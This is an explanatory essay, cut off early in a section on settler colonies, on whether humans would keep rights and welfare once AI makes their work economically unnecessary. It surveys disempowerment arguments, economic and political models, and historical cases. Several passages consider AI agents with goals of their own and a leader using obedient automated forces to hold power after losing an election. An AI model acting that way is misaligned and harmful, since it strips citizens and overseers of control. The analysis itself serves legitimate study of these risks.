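# Would people keep their rights and welfare if the economy no longer needed them?

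## The argument and what it assumes

Economic obsolescence means that a person's or group's work is worth less to others than the machines that can replace it. This has happened to particular trades many times. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask what would follow if it happened to nearly everyone, and especially whether governments and firms would keep protecting people they no longer needed.

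Protection here covers both rights and welfare. Rights are legally recognised claims, such as liberty, the vote, property and due process, and their enforcement in practice. Welfare is people's material living conditions: income, food, housing, health care and schooling. Social rights, which are rights to material support such as a minimum income, housing or health care, belong to both categories.

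In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief made the economic part of the argument by comparing workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced and then ended farms' dependence on horses, and he expected machines to do much the same to human labour. The historian Yuval Noah Harari added a political argument in *Homo Deus* (2016), which described a coming "useless class". He argued that modern states came to value every citizen partly because mass armies and factories needed enormous numbers of people, and that a state loses this reason when it fights and produces with machines.

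The horse comparison leaves out most of what matters for politics. A horse never owned the field it ploughed, could not vote, and had no say in how many foals its owner bred. Once it stopped being useful, it had nothing else to live on. People own things and hold legal claims, and the dispute is over whether those claims would survive. So the comparison shows only what happens to workers who have no property or rights, which is a narrower lesson than people usually draw from it.

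### The premises

Different authors put the argument differently, but most versions need something like these four premises:

1. Machines come to do nearly all useful work, so governments and firms cease to need most people as workers, taxpayers, officials or soldiers.
2. Institutions protect people partly because they need them.
3. Competition penalises institutions that spend on people without getting a return.
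4. Votes, law and moral conviction are too weak to keep up the protection alone, or they themselves rest on the need for people.

If all four hold, people's protection weakens. Being needed protects people because it gives them leverage, meaning they can harm rulers or employers by withholding work, taxes, military service, votes or obedience. For example, a strike hurts an employer only if the employer wants the strikers' work.

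The word "partly" matters because the premises don't establish how much of people's current protection depends on the economy needing them. Losing a tenth of that protection would be a nuisance, while losing nine tenths would be a disaster.

The claim about competition answers an obvious objection, that a decent government would look after its people whether it needed them or not. Perhaps it would, but a rival that spent the same money on machines might then outgrow or defeat it. The strength of this answer depends on how much of its output a state would have to spend on its people. In an economy many times richer than today's, keeping everyone at the present standard of living would take only a small share. The claim is strongest when rivals are so closely matched that even a small difference in spending could matter.

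The two halves of the fourth premise have different implications for votes, law and conviction. If these protections are merely weak, people could strengthen them in advance. If they instead depend on the state needing people, strengthening them on paper would achieve little. For example, a government might honour an election result only when soldiers and taxpayers would otherwise stop cooperating. This second version is hard to test in a modern democracy, because voters are largely the same people whose work and taxes the state needs.

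### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the argument. It describes a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. In this account, the loss happens because firms and governments keep choosing the cheaper and better option, and it requires neither an AI rebellion nor a planned coup. The work offers an argument and no data of its own. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version as a position paper, Kulveit and colleagues' *Position* (2025).

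The argument has six claims. The first is that large social systems such as governments and markets serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this. The second is that people keep these systems serving them in two ways: deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought. An economy that depends on workers, for example, has to keep them alive and able to work. The third claim follows from the second, and is that both kinds of influence weaken if AI takes over the labour and the thinking.

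The rest of the argument is about how the damage would grow. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI would obtain those rewards more effectively than people do. Harm in one system also spreads to others. For example, a company can turn profit into political influence, then use that influence to make more profit. If enough systems drift away from people's interests at the same time, people would end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to sustain themselves.

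The argument depends mostly on the unintended steering. Kulveit and colleagues say its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence. That is a fair point, but it also means there is no direct evidence. Researchers can only study partial cases, where rulers needed some people less than they used to, or less than rulers elsewhere did.

The argument about the state centers on tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. Most governments depend on taxing what their citizens produce, which gives them a reason to educate people and to encourage skilled work and invention. If AI produced most of the output, it would also generate most of the revenue, and that reason would weaken. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by rents rather than by taxing its people. A rent is income from owning a scarce asset, such as an oil field,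 rather than from work. The original definition of a rentier state counted only rents paid from abroad.

The security forces tie a government to its people more directly. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that treats the population badly enough risks its forces overthrowing it, or standing aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints. They would also let a government find and break up unrest early, which would make revolt less effective as a last resort.

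The reasoning about the legal system is more speculative. People now write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion in doing so. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to play a growing part in drafting statutes and perhaps in judging cases, until the law becomes too complex for citizens to use without AI's help. But cheap legal advice from AI might instead help people use the courts when they cannot afford a lawyer today. The direction of change seems less clear here than for the other two dependencies.

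They also anticipate the reply that a state could tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. They think this would not solve the problem, because people would depend on the state for income and would no longer have economic leverage over it.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays from 2025. They argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and because people affect who keeps power, whether by voting or by posing a credible threat to a regime. They use "intelligence curse" to mean the loss of the incentive to invest in people once AI supplies the work. They took the phrase from the resource curse, the disputed finding that states rich in oil or minerals tend to be less democratic or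 to serve their people worse.

Return on investment explains much of ordinary policy. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings gains when it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. The same motive explains why technology companies in Silicon Valley have given their staff free meals and laundry. Drago and Laine point out that nobody seriously expects the laundry to multiply revenue. The companies offered these perks because skilled employees could leave for a competitor. If the companies no longer needed those employees, they would stop providing the perks, and then the salaries.

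The argument has a gap when it turns to who keeps power. Political scientists call the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power the winning coalition. In a dictatorship it may be a few generals, but in a democracy it includes a large part of the electorate, and people who earn nothing can still vote. So on Drago and Laine's own scheme, AI could remove the return on investing in people without removing leaders' need for their support wherever elections are real. A general loss of protection would also require elections to become less effective at constraining leaders. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen. They think voting will continue, but politicians will rely on AI for the content of legislation, protest will stop working, and governments will face weaker consequences for rolling back civil liberties. This prediction about politics does not follow from the economics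 alone.

Drago and Laine concede that an incentive does not settle what a society will do, because cultures and institutions have strength and inertia of their own. They expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to give in to the incentive, and they think democracy is probably necessary to resist it. They still take incentives seriously because competition has shaped societies in the past. They borrow an example from MacInnes and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 paper that states must adopt whatever structure keeps them competitive. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated in that elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, so power spread out again. On this view, liberal democracy has flourished in the industrial age because free and educated populations made states strong, and a technology that let states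 be strong without such populations could undo it.

An example like this illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how long a society would resist an incentive. That length of time may matter most to people living through the transition.

### How much the argument could show

The argument's premises can support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that protection would weaken slightly. For example, a benefit might rise more slowly than prices, or a minister might find it a little easier to ignore a protest. This requires only that people are protected partly because the economy needs them. The strong conclusion is that protection would collapse, and most people would lose both their livelihoods and any way to object. This requires that economic need provides nearly all of the protection, or that the other protections would fail without it. Evidence that fits the weak conclusion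 is often wrongly used to support the strong one.

Kulveit and colleagues make a related distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than now, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying what people require.

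A government could also provide welfare without rights, or rights without welfare. It could pay generous incomes to people whom it forbids to organise, or hold honest elections while incomes sank. Over time, though, welfare without rights runs into the commitment problem, which is the difficulty of making a promise believable when whoever makes it will later be free to break it. Drago and Laine raise this problem about autocrats who buy off a population that threatens to revolt. Once the threat has gone, the autocrats can return to repression. If a ruler needs nothing from the people who receive an income, that income depends on the ruler's continued goodwill.

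The outcome also depends on how many people lose their economic value. When only some do, the rest still work, pay taxes and vote, and the fate of those displaced depends heavily on deservingness, the public's judgement of who should get help and why. When nearly everyone does, no working majority is left to look down on the idle, and most voters share an interest in generous support. But no large group can then strike or withhold taxes on anyone's behalf. Evidence about today's unemployed may therefore overstate the resentment people would face in a world without work, and it surely overstates the number of useful allies they would have.

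### Whether people will stop being needed

Many economists doubt that human work will lose its value. They usually answer the comparison with horses by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, they cannot do everything at once, so both sides gain when people do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. This makes some trade worthwhile, but as the example of horses shows, it does not guarantee a wage that a person can live on. Another reason for doubt is that people may still want to be served by humans. Most parents, for example, would rather leave their children with a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that the wish for teachers may well survive even if the incentive to fund schools does not. The economist Pascual Restrepo is sceptical of this argument for another reason. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he suggests that enough computing power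 could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether a parent would really keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor.

Restrepo's model is the most useful treatment of the dispute because it partly supports both sides. He assumes that computing power grows without limit and that we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning we know how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. He then separates bottleneck work, without which growth stalls, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. The economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, because if only people did a bottleneck task, its quantity would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, until adding machines became worthwhile. People may keep doing some supplementary work. He lists policing and national security as examples of bottleneck work and judicial work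 as an example of supplementary work. If that is right, policing would be automated, while judges might still be human.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output settles at A × (Q + L). Q is the economy's computing power, L is the computing power needed to reproduce everything people do, and A is a constant. People still earn wages because each hour of their work saves computing power that has other uses. The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, is L ÷ (Q + L). It falls towards zero because Q grows without limit while L is bounded.

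Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and do better. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land and energy are scarce too, the people in the zone must compete with machines for them. Restrepo answers that people also own the land, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise. That is true as long as somebody enforces their ownership, so his result assumes the very protection whose survival is in question.

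Workers' leverage over a ruler depends on the share of output that a general strike would remove, not on their wages. In this model, that share tends to zero even though wages stay respectable. Taxes on wages also tend to zero as a share of what the state could raise. Restrepo's summary is that "we would not be missed". People could therefore keep decent earnings and still lose their leverage over those who govern them, so the argument does not need mass destitution, or even mass unemployment, to get started. The economy may be far from this limit, though. Restrepo cites estimates that put the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers together could do the work of only about 1,000 to 100,000 people, unless AI can do a person's work with far less computation than a brain uses.

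Employment figures so far show nothing like general obsolescence. The August update of the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses American payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Total employment in the sample grew about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI grew about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose about 10% in the less exposed ones. This leaves employment in the exposed group 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners. It appears where people use AI to replace tasks, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused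 the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, judged the AI explanation flawed.

Other studies find less evidence of an effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked American survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This need not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to find a programming job and takes another one is missing from that study's programming figures but counted as employed in the survey. Statistics Canada,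 using data to August 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring or raised separations, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Estimates of AI's overall effect on employment are small. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reported the bank's estimate that AI was reducing American employment by a net 16,000 or so jobs a month. By comparison, employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, when unemployment was 4.1%, according to official figures cited in PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026). Fairlie and Wu suggest that studies disagree and mostly find little effect partly because nearly all the evidence comes from before firms used AI widely.

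## Formal models of why rulers protect their people

Economists and political scientists were modelling why rulers share money and power long before AI became a new reason to do so. The models are too drastically simplified to use as forecasts, but building one requires stating exactly who can hurt a ruler and how badly. People who argue about economic obsolescence tend to rush through that step.

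### Revolt, promises and the vote

In the nineteenth century, the elites of several European countries gave the vote to poorer people, who could then use it to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites did this because they feared revolution and a promise to share their wealth would not have been believed without the vote. Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, defended it in similar terms: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

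In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority, and each period (a year, say) goes as follows:

1. Everyone learns how dangerous the year is. In a quiet year a revolution would destroy the whole economy, so nobody attempts one. In a dangerous year, which comes with probability q, much of the economy would survive.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it does not, it chooses how heavily to tax income, and the state shares out the proceeds equally.
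3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, after which the poor divide what is left and the elite has nothing.
4. If the elite has extended the vote, the poor majority sets the tax that year and in every later year.

In quiet years the elite pays nothing, because nobody can make it pay. This undermines any offer of money it makes in a dangerous year, since the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. The size of this commitment problem depends on how often dangerous years occur. For illustration, suppose that people value each year 95% as much as the year before. A vote that secures the highest possible transfer every year is then worth 20 years of transfers at today's value. If one year in ten is dangerous, the elite's promise is worth only 2.9 years of transfers, because after this year people expect payment in just a tenth of the years to come.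 If nine years in ten are dangerous, the promise is worth 18.1, nearly as much as the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main result follows from this comparison. The elite has to extend the vote when dangerous years are rare, because temporary payments won't prevent a revolution, but payments are enough when such years are common. A well-organised population that can often threaten revolt is therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while Britain and France extended the franchise. They give a related account of South Korea and Taiwan, where governments afraid of communism redistributed land early and democracy came much later. Greater inequality makes the elite more likely to extend the vote, because it makes revolution more attractive and temporary payments less likely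 to be enough.

Acemoglu and Robinson corrected *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* in 2018, so the paper's exact cut-off between giving money and giving votes needs some care. The argument about obsolescence uses only the broad logic, which other writers still rely on. In *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, the elite shares just enough to prevent a revolt. Revolution then never happens, but the threat of it always determines how much the elite shares, which makes the threat hard to study. A peaceful country may pay pensions partly because its rulers fear unrest, even if nobody mentions that fear, and people might learn that it had gone only when the pensions began to shrink.

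The model also depends on Acemoglu and Robinson's explicit assumption that the elite can never take the vote back. They defend it by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed political parties. But their account of France includes a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon carried out his coup the next year.

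Whether people keep their rights after permanently losing their leverage depends almost entirely on this assumption. If the vote lasts by itself once people have won it, then most people in today's democracies, who already have it, would keep it even after they stopped being a threat. But if it lasts because taking it away would provoke them, then, like rulers' other promises, it is secure only while they remain a threat.

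### What automation changes

A simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, separates the effect of losing wages from the effect of losing the ability to revolt. It covers a single year, which removes the commitment problem, and it includes the possibility that a revolt fails.

Let total income be 100 and the elite's share be θ, so that everyone else earns 100 × (1 − θ). A revolt succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, it destroys a share μ of all income and the rebels take the rest. If it fails, they get nothing. A revolt therefore brings them 100 × p(1 − μ) on average. They will stay quiet if their earnings plus a transfer from the elite come to at least that much, so the smallest transfer that prevents a revolt is:

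100 × max(0, p(1 − μ) − (1 − θ))

This illustration sets μ at 0.4 throughout:

| Situation | Elite's share (θ) | Chance that a revolt succeeds (p) | Transfer needed | People's total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6 | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Machines do most of the work | 0.95 | 1 | 55 | 60 |
| Machines also do the work of soldiers and police | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

In this model, when people lose most of their wages and nothing else changes, the elite has to give them more, because people with lower wages have less to lose by revolting. Their total income stays at 60, but most of it now comes from the elite. It collapses only if p, the chance of a successful revolt, also falls sharply. With θ at 0.95, the transfer disappears once p falls below about 0.08. Protection therefore fails in the model only if rulers automate force as well as work.

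People would lose less in the last case if the economy also grew. Suppose automation made the economy ten times larger while people still earned 5. Even a revolt with a 5% chance of success would then be worth 30 to them, so the elite would have to pay them 25 to prevent it. That would leave them with half their old income. This resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that here people also become poorer in absolute terms.

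The share that a revolt would destroy also matters, and automation could raise or lower it. Acemoglu and Robinson note that skills are harder to seize than some other assets, so rebels might gain more by capturing an economy made mostly of machines. But if the owners could disable their machines remotely, rebels might win and have very little to divide. That would remove the reason to share even if the army were still human, so the lesson about force holds only while the economy remains worth capturing.

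### Whether AI would make revolt hopeless

Kulveit and colleagues and *The Intelligence Curse* both predict that AI will make revolt harder. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) supports part of this. It describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed to keep a whole population under surveillance, and an international market that supplies the technology to governments of every type. The saving in labour may matter more than the saving in money, because a secret police force without this technology needs many people to listen to everyone's conversations, and any of them might sympathise with what they hear.

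In *Liberalism Forever*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib are less sure that the balance will shift towards the state. They defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, and they accept that elites would have no special reason to share if the risk of revolution fell to zero. But they think new weapons may strengthen citizens as well as governments. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that technology may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to get. Leaders would then have more to fear from the public than they do now.

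This is possible, but the worked example suggests that a weapon that wrecks an economy is a poor tool for taking it over. If a revolt had an even chance of success but destroyed 90% of income, it would bring the rebels 5 on average, which is no more than they already earn in the automated economy, so the elite would not need to concede anything. People could instead threaten destruction without hoping to gain from it, as nuclear powers do. But a small group with such a weapon can bargain for itself and leave everyone else out, and its existence would give the government a good excuse to watch everybody more closely. Weapons that let a large crowd resist an army without doing much damage to the economy would help ordinary people far more.

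Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with leaders and might lead them to want redistribution themselves. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that authoritarian states will become less secure in the long run because autonomous agents can break the law and undermine the regime. Either development would threaten a dictator, but it would help people only if the agents cared about them or the ruler needed human allies against the agents. Otherwise, a ruler who feared his AI agents would have reason to buy off the agents rather than the people.

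### How many supporters a leader needs

A revolution can overthrow leaders, but a rival can also replace them and leave the system as it is. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in 2003, starts from the second danger. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Under a directly elected president, the selectorate is more or less all adults and the winning coalition is half of them. In a parliamentary system like Britain's, a quarter can be enough, because a party needs only half the votes in half the districts.

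Leaders keep their coalition of supporters by spending on two kinds of goods. Private goods, such as padded contracts and luxuries, go only to coalition members, so they cost more with every member added. Public goods, such as clean air or national defence, benefit everyone. A leader who divides a million dollars among 100 generals can give each $10,000, which may well buy some loyalty. If the same money had to be divided among 10 million voters, each would get ten cents, and the leader would win more support by spending it on a public good such as a bridge.

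The size of the coalition also affects how hard the leader has to work to keep its members loyal. Once in office, a successful challenger can drop the people who helped him and bring in others he prefers. Someone in a coalition of 100 drawn from a selectorate of 10,000 might have only a 1% chance of a lasting place under the new leader, so defecting is a bad gamble even if the challenger offers more today. Consistent with this account, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that after five years in office, a leader with a small coalition faced less than a sixth of the risk of removal he had faced in his first month. For leaders with large coalitions, the risk hardly changed.

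This basic theory doesn't require a leader's supporters to have jobs, so becoming economically unnecessary wouldn't by itself harm people as long as the winning coalition stayed large. Work matters in the theory through its effect on the government's revenue.

### Leaders whose revenue needs no workers

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added revolution and public finance to the theory. In their model, a government has two sources of money. One is a tax on what people produce, which yields more when the government provides public goods, because healthy, informed and mobile people are more productive. The other is "free resources", money that arrives whatever the people do, such as oil revenue or foreign aid.

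Some public goods, including free assembly, free speech, a free press and open government, help people trade and work but also make it easier to organise against the government. For example, someone who wants to join a protest in the next town has to hear about it and be able to get there.

A leader who faces serious unrest can provide more public goods, so that people have less reason to revolt, or restrict the ones that help them organise, so that a revolt is less likely to succeed. Restricting them also makes the economy less productive. A leader who relies on taxing people's work then loses revenue just when he needs money for his supporters, while one whose money comes from an oil field loses much less. So leaders with small coalitions and plenty of free resources tend to restrict these goods, while leaders who depend on taxed work tend to provide more public goods, especially if their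 coalitions are already fairly large.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that the threat of revolution is greatest for leaders with mid-sized coalitions. People under a narrow dictatorship may be desperate for change but unable to organise, while people in a broad democracy can organise but have little wish to overthrow the system. In the paper's numerical example, leaders face a credible threat when the coalition has between 39 and 662 members. They restrict public goods if it has up to 494 members and expand them if it is larger. These figures come from assumed formulas, so only the pattern is meaningful. In the simulations, more free resources usually widened the range of coalition sizes at which leaders faced a threat, and made leaders more likely to respond by restricting public goods.

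The response can then change the political system. After a leader restricts public goods, supporters depend more on private rewards, which would be larger if fewer people shared them. The coalition therefore resists less when the leader wants to shrink it. As an example of a purge, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe how Saddam Hussein called Iraq's leading officials to a meeting in 1979 and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators. As guards led them away, the remaining men began to cheer. By contrast, a leader who is already buying off the public with public goods finds it easier to govern with a larger coalition, because the supporters then want the same things as the public.

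Tax revenue from AI firms would resemble free resources if it did not depend on people being free to talk, travel and meet. A government could then close newspapers and ban marches without losing much income. This threatens rights in particular, because the same government might go on paying generous benefits. In the model, it has more reason to worry about a free press than about a well-fed population. It is uncertain how close the resemblance would be, because AI firms might need reliable courts and an open exchange of information, while oil production needs fairly little of either.

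Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested these predictions, partly with data on oil income, whose political effects researchers still dispute. They report that under revolutionary pressure, governments with free resources became more authoritarian, while governments without them became more democratic. In their study of leaders' survival, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of national income roughly halved the risk of removal for leaders with small coalitions, but made no detectable difference for those with the largest. So money that did not depend on workers did not by itself free democratic leaders from needing their voters' support.

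Public unrest is also only one of the pressures on a leader. In a later test of the theory, Smith (2023) found that the size and direction of institutional change depended on whether the masses or the elites posed the greater threat, and that institutions were most volatile when both posed a threat. Automation could weaken the public while leaving generals, ministers and company owners as dangerous to the leader as before. The leader would then have good reason to design institutions to manage the threat from those rivals.

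### A tax base that can leave

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that a government may let taxpayers influence policy so that they will pay more willingly, and that people with mobile assets get the better bargain. Unlike a farmer, whose land cannot be moved, a merchant can ship his goods to another port, so the government has to offer him more, perhaps including a say in how it spends his money. Bates and Lien had the rise of parliaments in Western Europe in mind. They also saw that their argument showed democracy's limits, since this kind of bargaining gives influence to particular groups rather than to everyone.

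On this account, paying tax gives people a voice only if the government fears losing the revenue. If AI produced most of the taxable income, this influence would pass to whoever owned the AI and could move it abroad. Goldstein and Salib see the government's dependence on AI owners as a reason for hope. They argue that citizens who owned the AI systems could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to shut down production, much as workers now strike. They recognise that politics might look very different depending on who the owners are, but they expect redistribution to spread ownership.

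Owning shares may not give people much power, however. Someone who holds a few shares in an AI company through a pension fund can't switch off a data centre, and millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together. The company's managers could switch it off, but they might want something quite different from the government than the shareholders do.

Mobile wealth also limits how much voters can take in tax. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people can move capital into home production, which is less productive but escapes tax. If capital earned 60% as much there as in the taxed economy, the highest workable tax rate would be 40%, since at any higher rate everyone would hide their capital. AI firms that could easily relocate would have a similar effect, which could reduce the income available for redistribution even in a country whose elections worked perfectly.

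The historical basis of the tax-bargaining account is also open to question. Boucoyannis (2015) suggests that people are more likely to demand accountability in response to taxes that the state already collects effectively. If that is right, the state first became strong enough to collect the tax and the public made its demands afterwards, so governments did not simply trade representation for money they could not otherwise get.

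### Voters who do not work

Goldstein and Salib apply selectorate theory to an economy run by AI and see no obvious reason for it to fail. They argue that leaders will still want to stay in office and, in a democracy, will need the support of a very large number of people. Public goods will therefore remain the cheapest way to keep that support, whether or not the voters work.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's equations suggest that this is mostly right but slightly too optimistic, because a public good that raises tax revenue pays back part of its own cost. If a school costs 100 and eventually brings in 60 in extra taxes from its pupils, its real cost to the government is 40. If the pupils' work will never bring in taxes, the real cost is 100. Voters may still want the school, and a government with large revenues from AI may easily afford it, but that government would have lost one of its two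 reasons to build it. This fits the weak version of the obsolescence argument much better than the strong one.

Selectorate theory also deals mainly with goods that everyone can enjoy at once, and an income for people without work is not one of them. Paying each person $1,000 a month costs twice as much if there are twice as many people. Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to pay such an income for a separate reason, which is that voters do not want to starve. Even if one private company owned all the AI, they think a majority could easily vote to seize its wealth or regulate it heavily, because its owners would have so few votes.

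Democracies do not always redistribute as readily as this suggests, though. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu, Robinson and colleagues found that becoming democratic does not lead to a uniform fall in inequality after taxes. Inequality tends to rise under some conditions, for example where land ownership is very unequal. Acemoglu and Robinson, who built the best-known model of voting and redistribution, have therefore reported that its simplest prediction often fails.

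The more serious difficulty is that Goldstein and Salib assume elections would still decide who rules. The winning coalition consists of the people whose support a leader needs, regardless of the constitution. If a president who lost an election could run the ministries and the army with AI systems that obeyed him, he might stay in office with the support of only the few people who maintained those systems. The country would still have tens of millions of voters, but its winning coalition would be tiny, and selectorate theory would predict that he would give private rewards to that coalition and neglect everyone else.

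Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also assume that every leader would like a smaller coalition and lacks only the means to get one. Goldstein and Salib answer that regular elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent this sort of concentration of power, and that a diverse democratic society would have no reason to agree to it. This is a good reply to the idea that people would knowingly hand over power, but it is less convincing when an incumbent takes control of automated forces step by step, since he would not need their agreement.

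### What the models leave out

Moral conviction plays almost no role in any of these models. Acemoglu and Robinson consider whether elites extended the vote because their values had changed, which they call the Enlightenment view. They think fear of revolution mattered more in extending the vote to the poor, but they accept that other causes probably contributed, especially to votes for women. The models can represent a general who shares the protesters' beliefs only as an unexplained change in the chance that a revolt succeeds.

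Habit is missing because Acemoglu and Robinson mostly study strategies that depend only on current conditions. An elite that has paid pensions for fifty years therefore behaves exactly like one that has never paid any. When they relax this restriction in an appendix, temporary payments prevent revolution in a wider range of cases, so a history of kept promises can partly substitute for a formal guarantee. But the elite in that version still faces possible future revolts, so the result doesn't show how long a habit would survive if revolt became impossible.

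Acemoglu and Robinson also simplify by treating the poor as a single player. They set aside the possibility that each person stays out of a revolt because they expect everyone else to, and they assume that the state cannot target taxes and transfers at particular people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith criticise the model for not allowing a regime to buy off some of the poor and ignore the rest. This omission could matter a great deal with AI, because a government that knew which few thousand people could lead a revolt could pay or imprison them and avoid the cost of looking after everyone.

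On the other hand, the models leave out goodwill, which probably makes them too pessimistic about rich societies. In the version of the worked example where the economy grows to 1,000 and people earn only 5, restoring their old income of 60 would cost the elite 55, or 5.5% of total income. An uneasy conscience or a wish to live in a pleasant country might be enough to make the elite pay that. We can't learn from the models whether people with unchecked power would keep feeling either.

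## Historical cases of people whose work was not wanted

Landlords, settlers and governments have at times held nearly unchecked power over people whose work they did not want, and their conduct gives some idea of how far conscience restrained them. Four cases are especially well documented: tenants in the Scottish Highlands, indigenous peoples in settler colonies, black South Africans under apartheid, and disabled patients in Nazi Germany. All four ended in serious harm, so the harm alone is little evidence of its cause. The best evidence comes from comparing people within each case who were in similar positions but whose work differed in value.

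### The Highland Clearances

From about 1760 to 1860, landlords in the Highlands and islands of Scotland evicted tens of thousands of tenants and let the land to sheep farmers, who could pay much higher rents. Nobody counted the evictions across the region. On the Sutherland estate, the largest, agents of the Countess of Sutherland and her husband removed between 5,000 and 10,000 people from 1807 to 1821.

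At first the landlords did not want these people to go far. They moved them to crofts, coastal plots too small to feed a family, so that the tenants would have to fish or burn seaweed to make kelp, an ash used in glass and soap. War with France had cut off foreign supplies and pushed up the price of kelp, and making it took many workers. Highland landowners, worried about losing workers to North America, lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which made the crossing far more expensive. Its supporters presented it as a safety measure. Landlords also wanted soldiers. Andrew Mackillop's *More Fruitful than the Soil* (2000) describes how they gave families land in return for recruits to the regiments they raised for the Crown.

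Peace in 1815 ended the demand for recruits, and cheaper imports ruined the kelp trade in the 1820s. When blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846, many landlords wanted the crofters gone. They paid for nearly 11,000 people to emigrate over the next ten years, and a charitable society sent about 5,000 more to Australia. Witnesses on the islands of South Uist and Barra described agents dragging people aboard ship in 1851.

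The same class of landlords first tried to stop their tenants from leaving and later made them leave. The tenants had few rights in either period. Most held their land from year to year, almost none could vote, and the Scottish poor law gave able-bodied people no right to relief. Custom had given them some protection, because families who had followed a clan chief were believed to be entitled to stay on clan land, but the courts had never recognised this and the tenants lost it.

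Debt, population growth, a fashion for agricultural "improvement" and contempt for Gaelic speakers all contributed to the Highland Clearances. T. M. Devine's *The Scottish Clearances* (2018) shows that Lowland landowners also removed many people, but with much less outcry, partly because nearby towns and farms offered other work.

Two later events fit the obsolescence argument badly. The blight did not cause mass death as it did in Ireland, and Devine's earlier book *The Great Highland Famine* (1988) gives much of the credit to relief from churches, charities and some landlords. The people they fed had almost no economic value to anyone. In 1886 Parliament gave the remaining crofters secure tenure and fair rents, after rent strikes, land occupations and an 1884 reform that gave many crofters the vote. A rent strike is a form of leverage that depends on holding land rather than on doing useful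 work.

### Settler colonies

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers in countries such as Australia and the United States mainly wanted territory, and that the people already living there were in the way. He called this a "logic of elimination". The term covers killing, expulsion, confinement to reserves, and taking children away to raise them as white, so it is broader than genocide.

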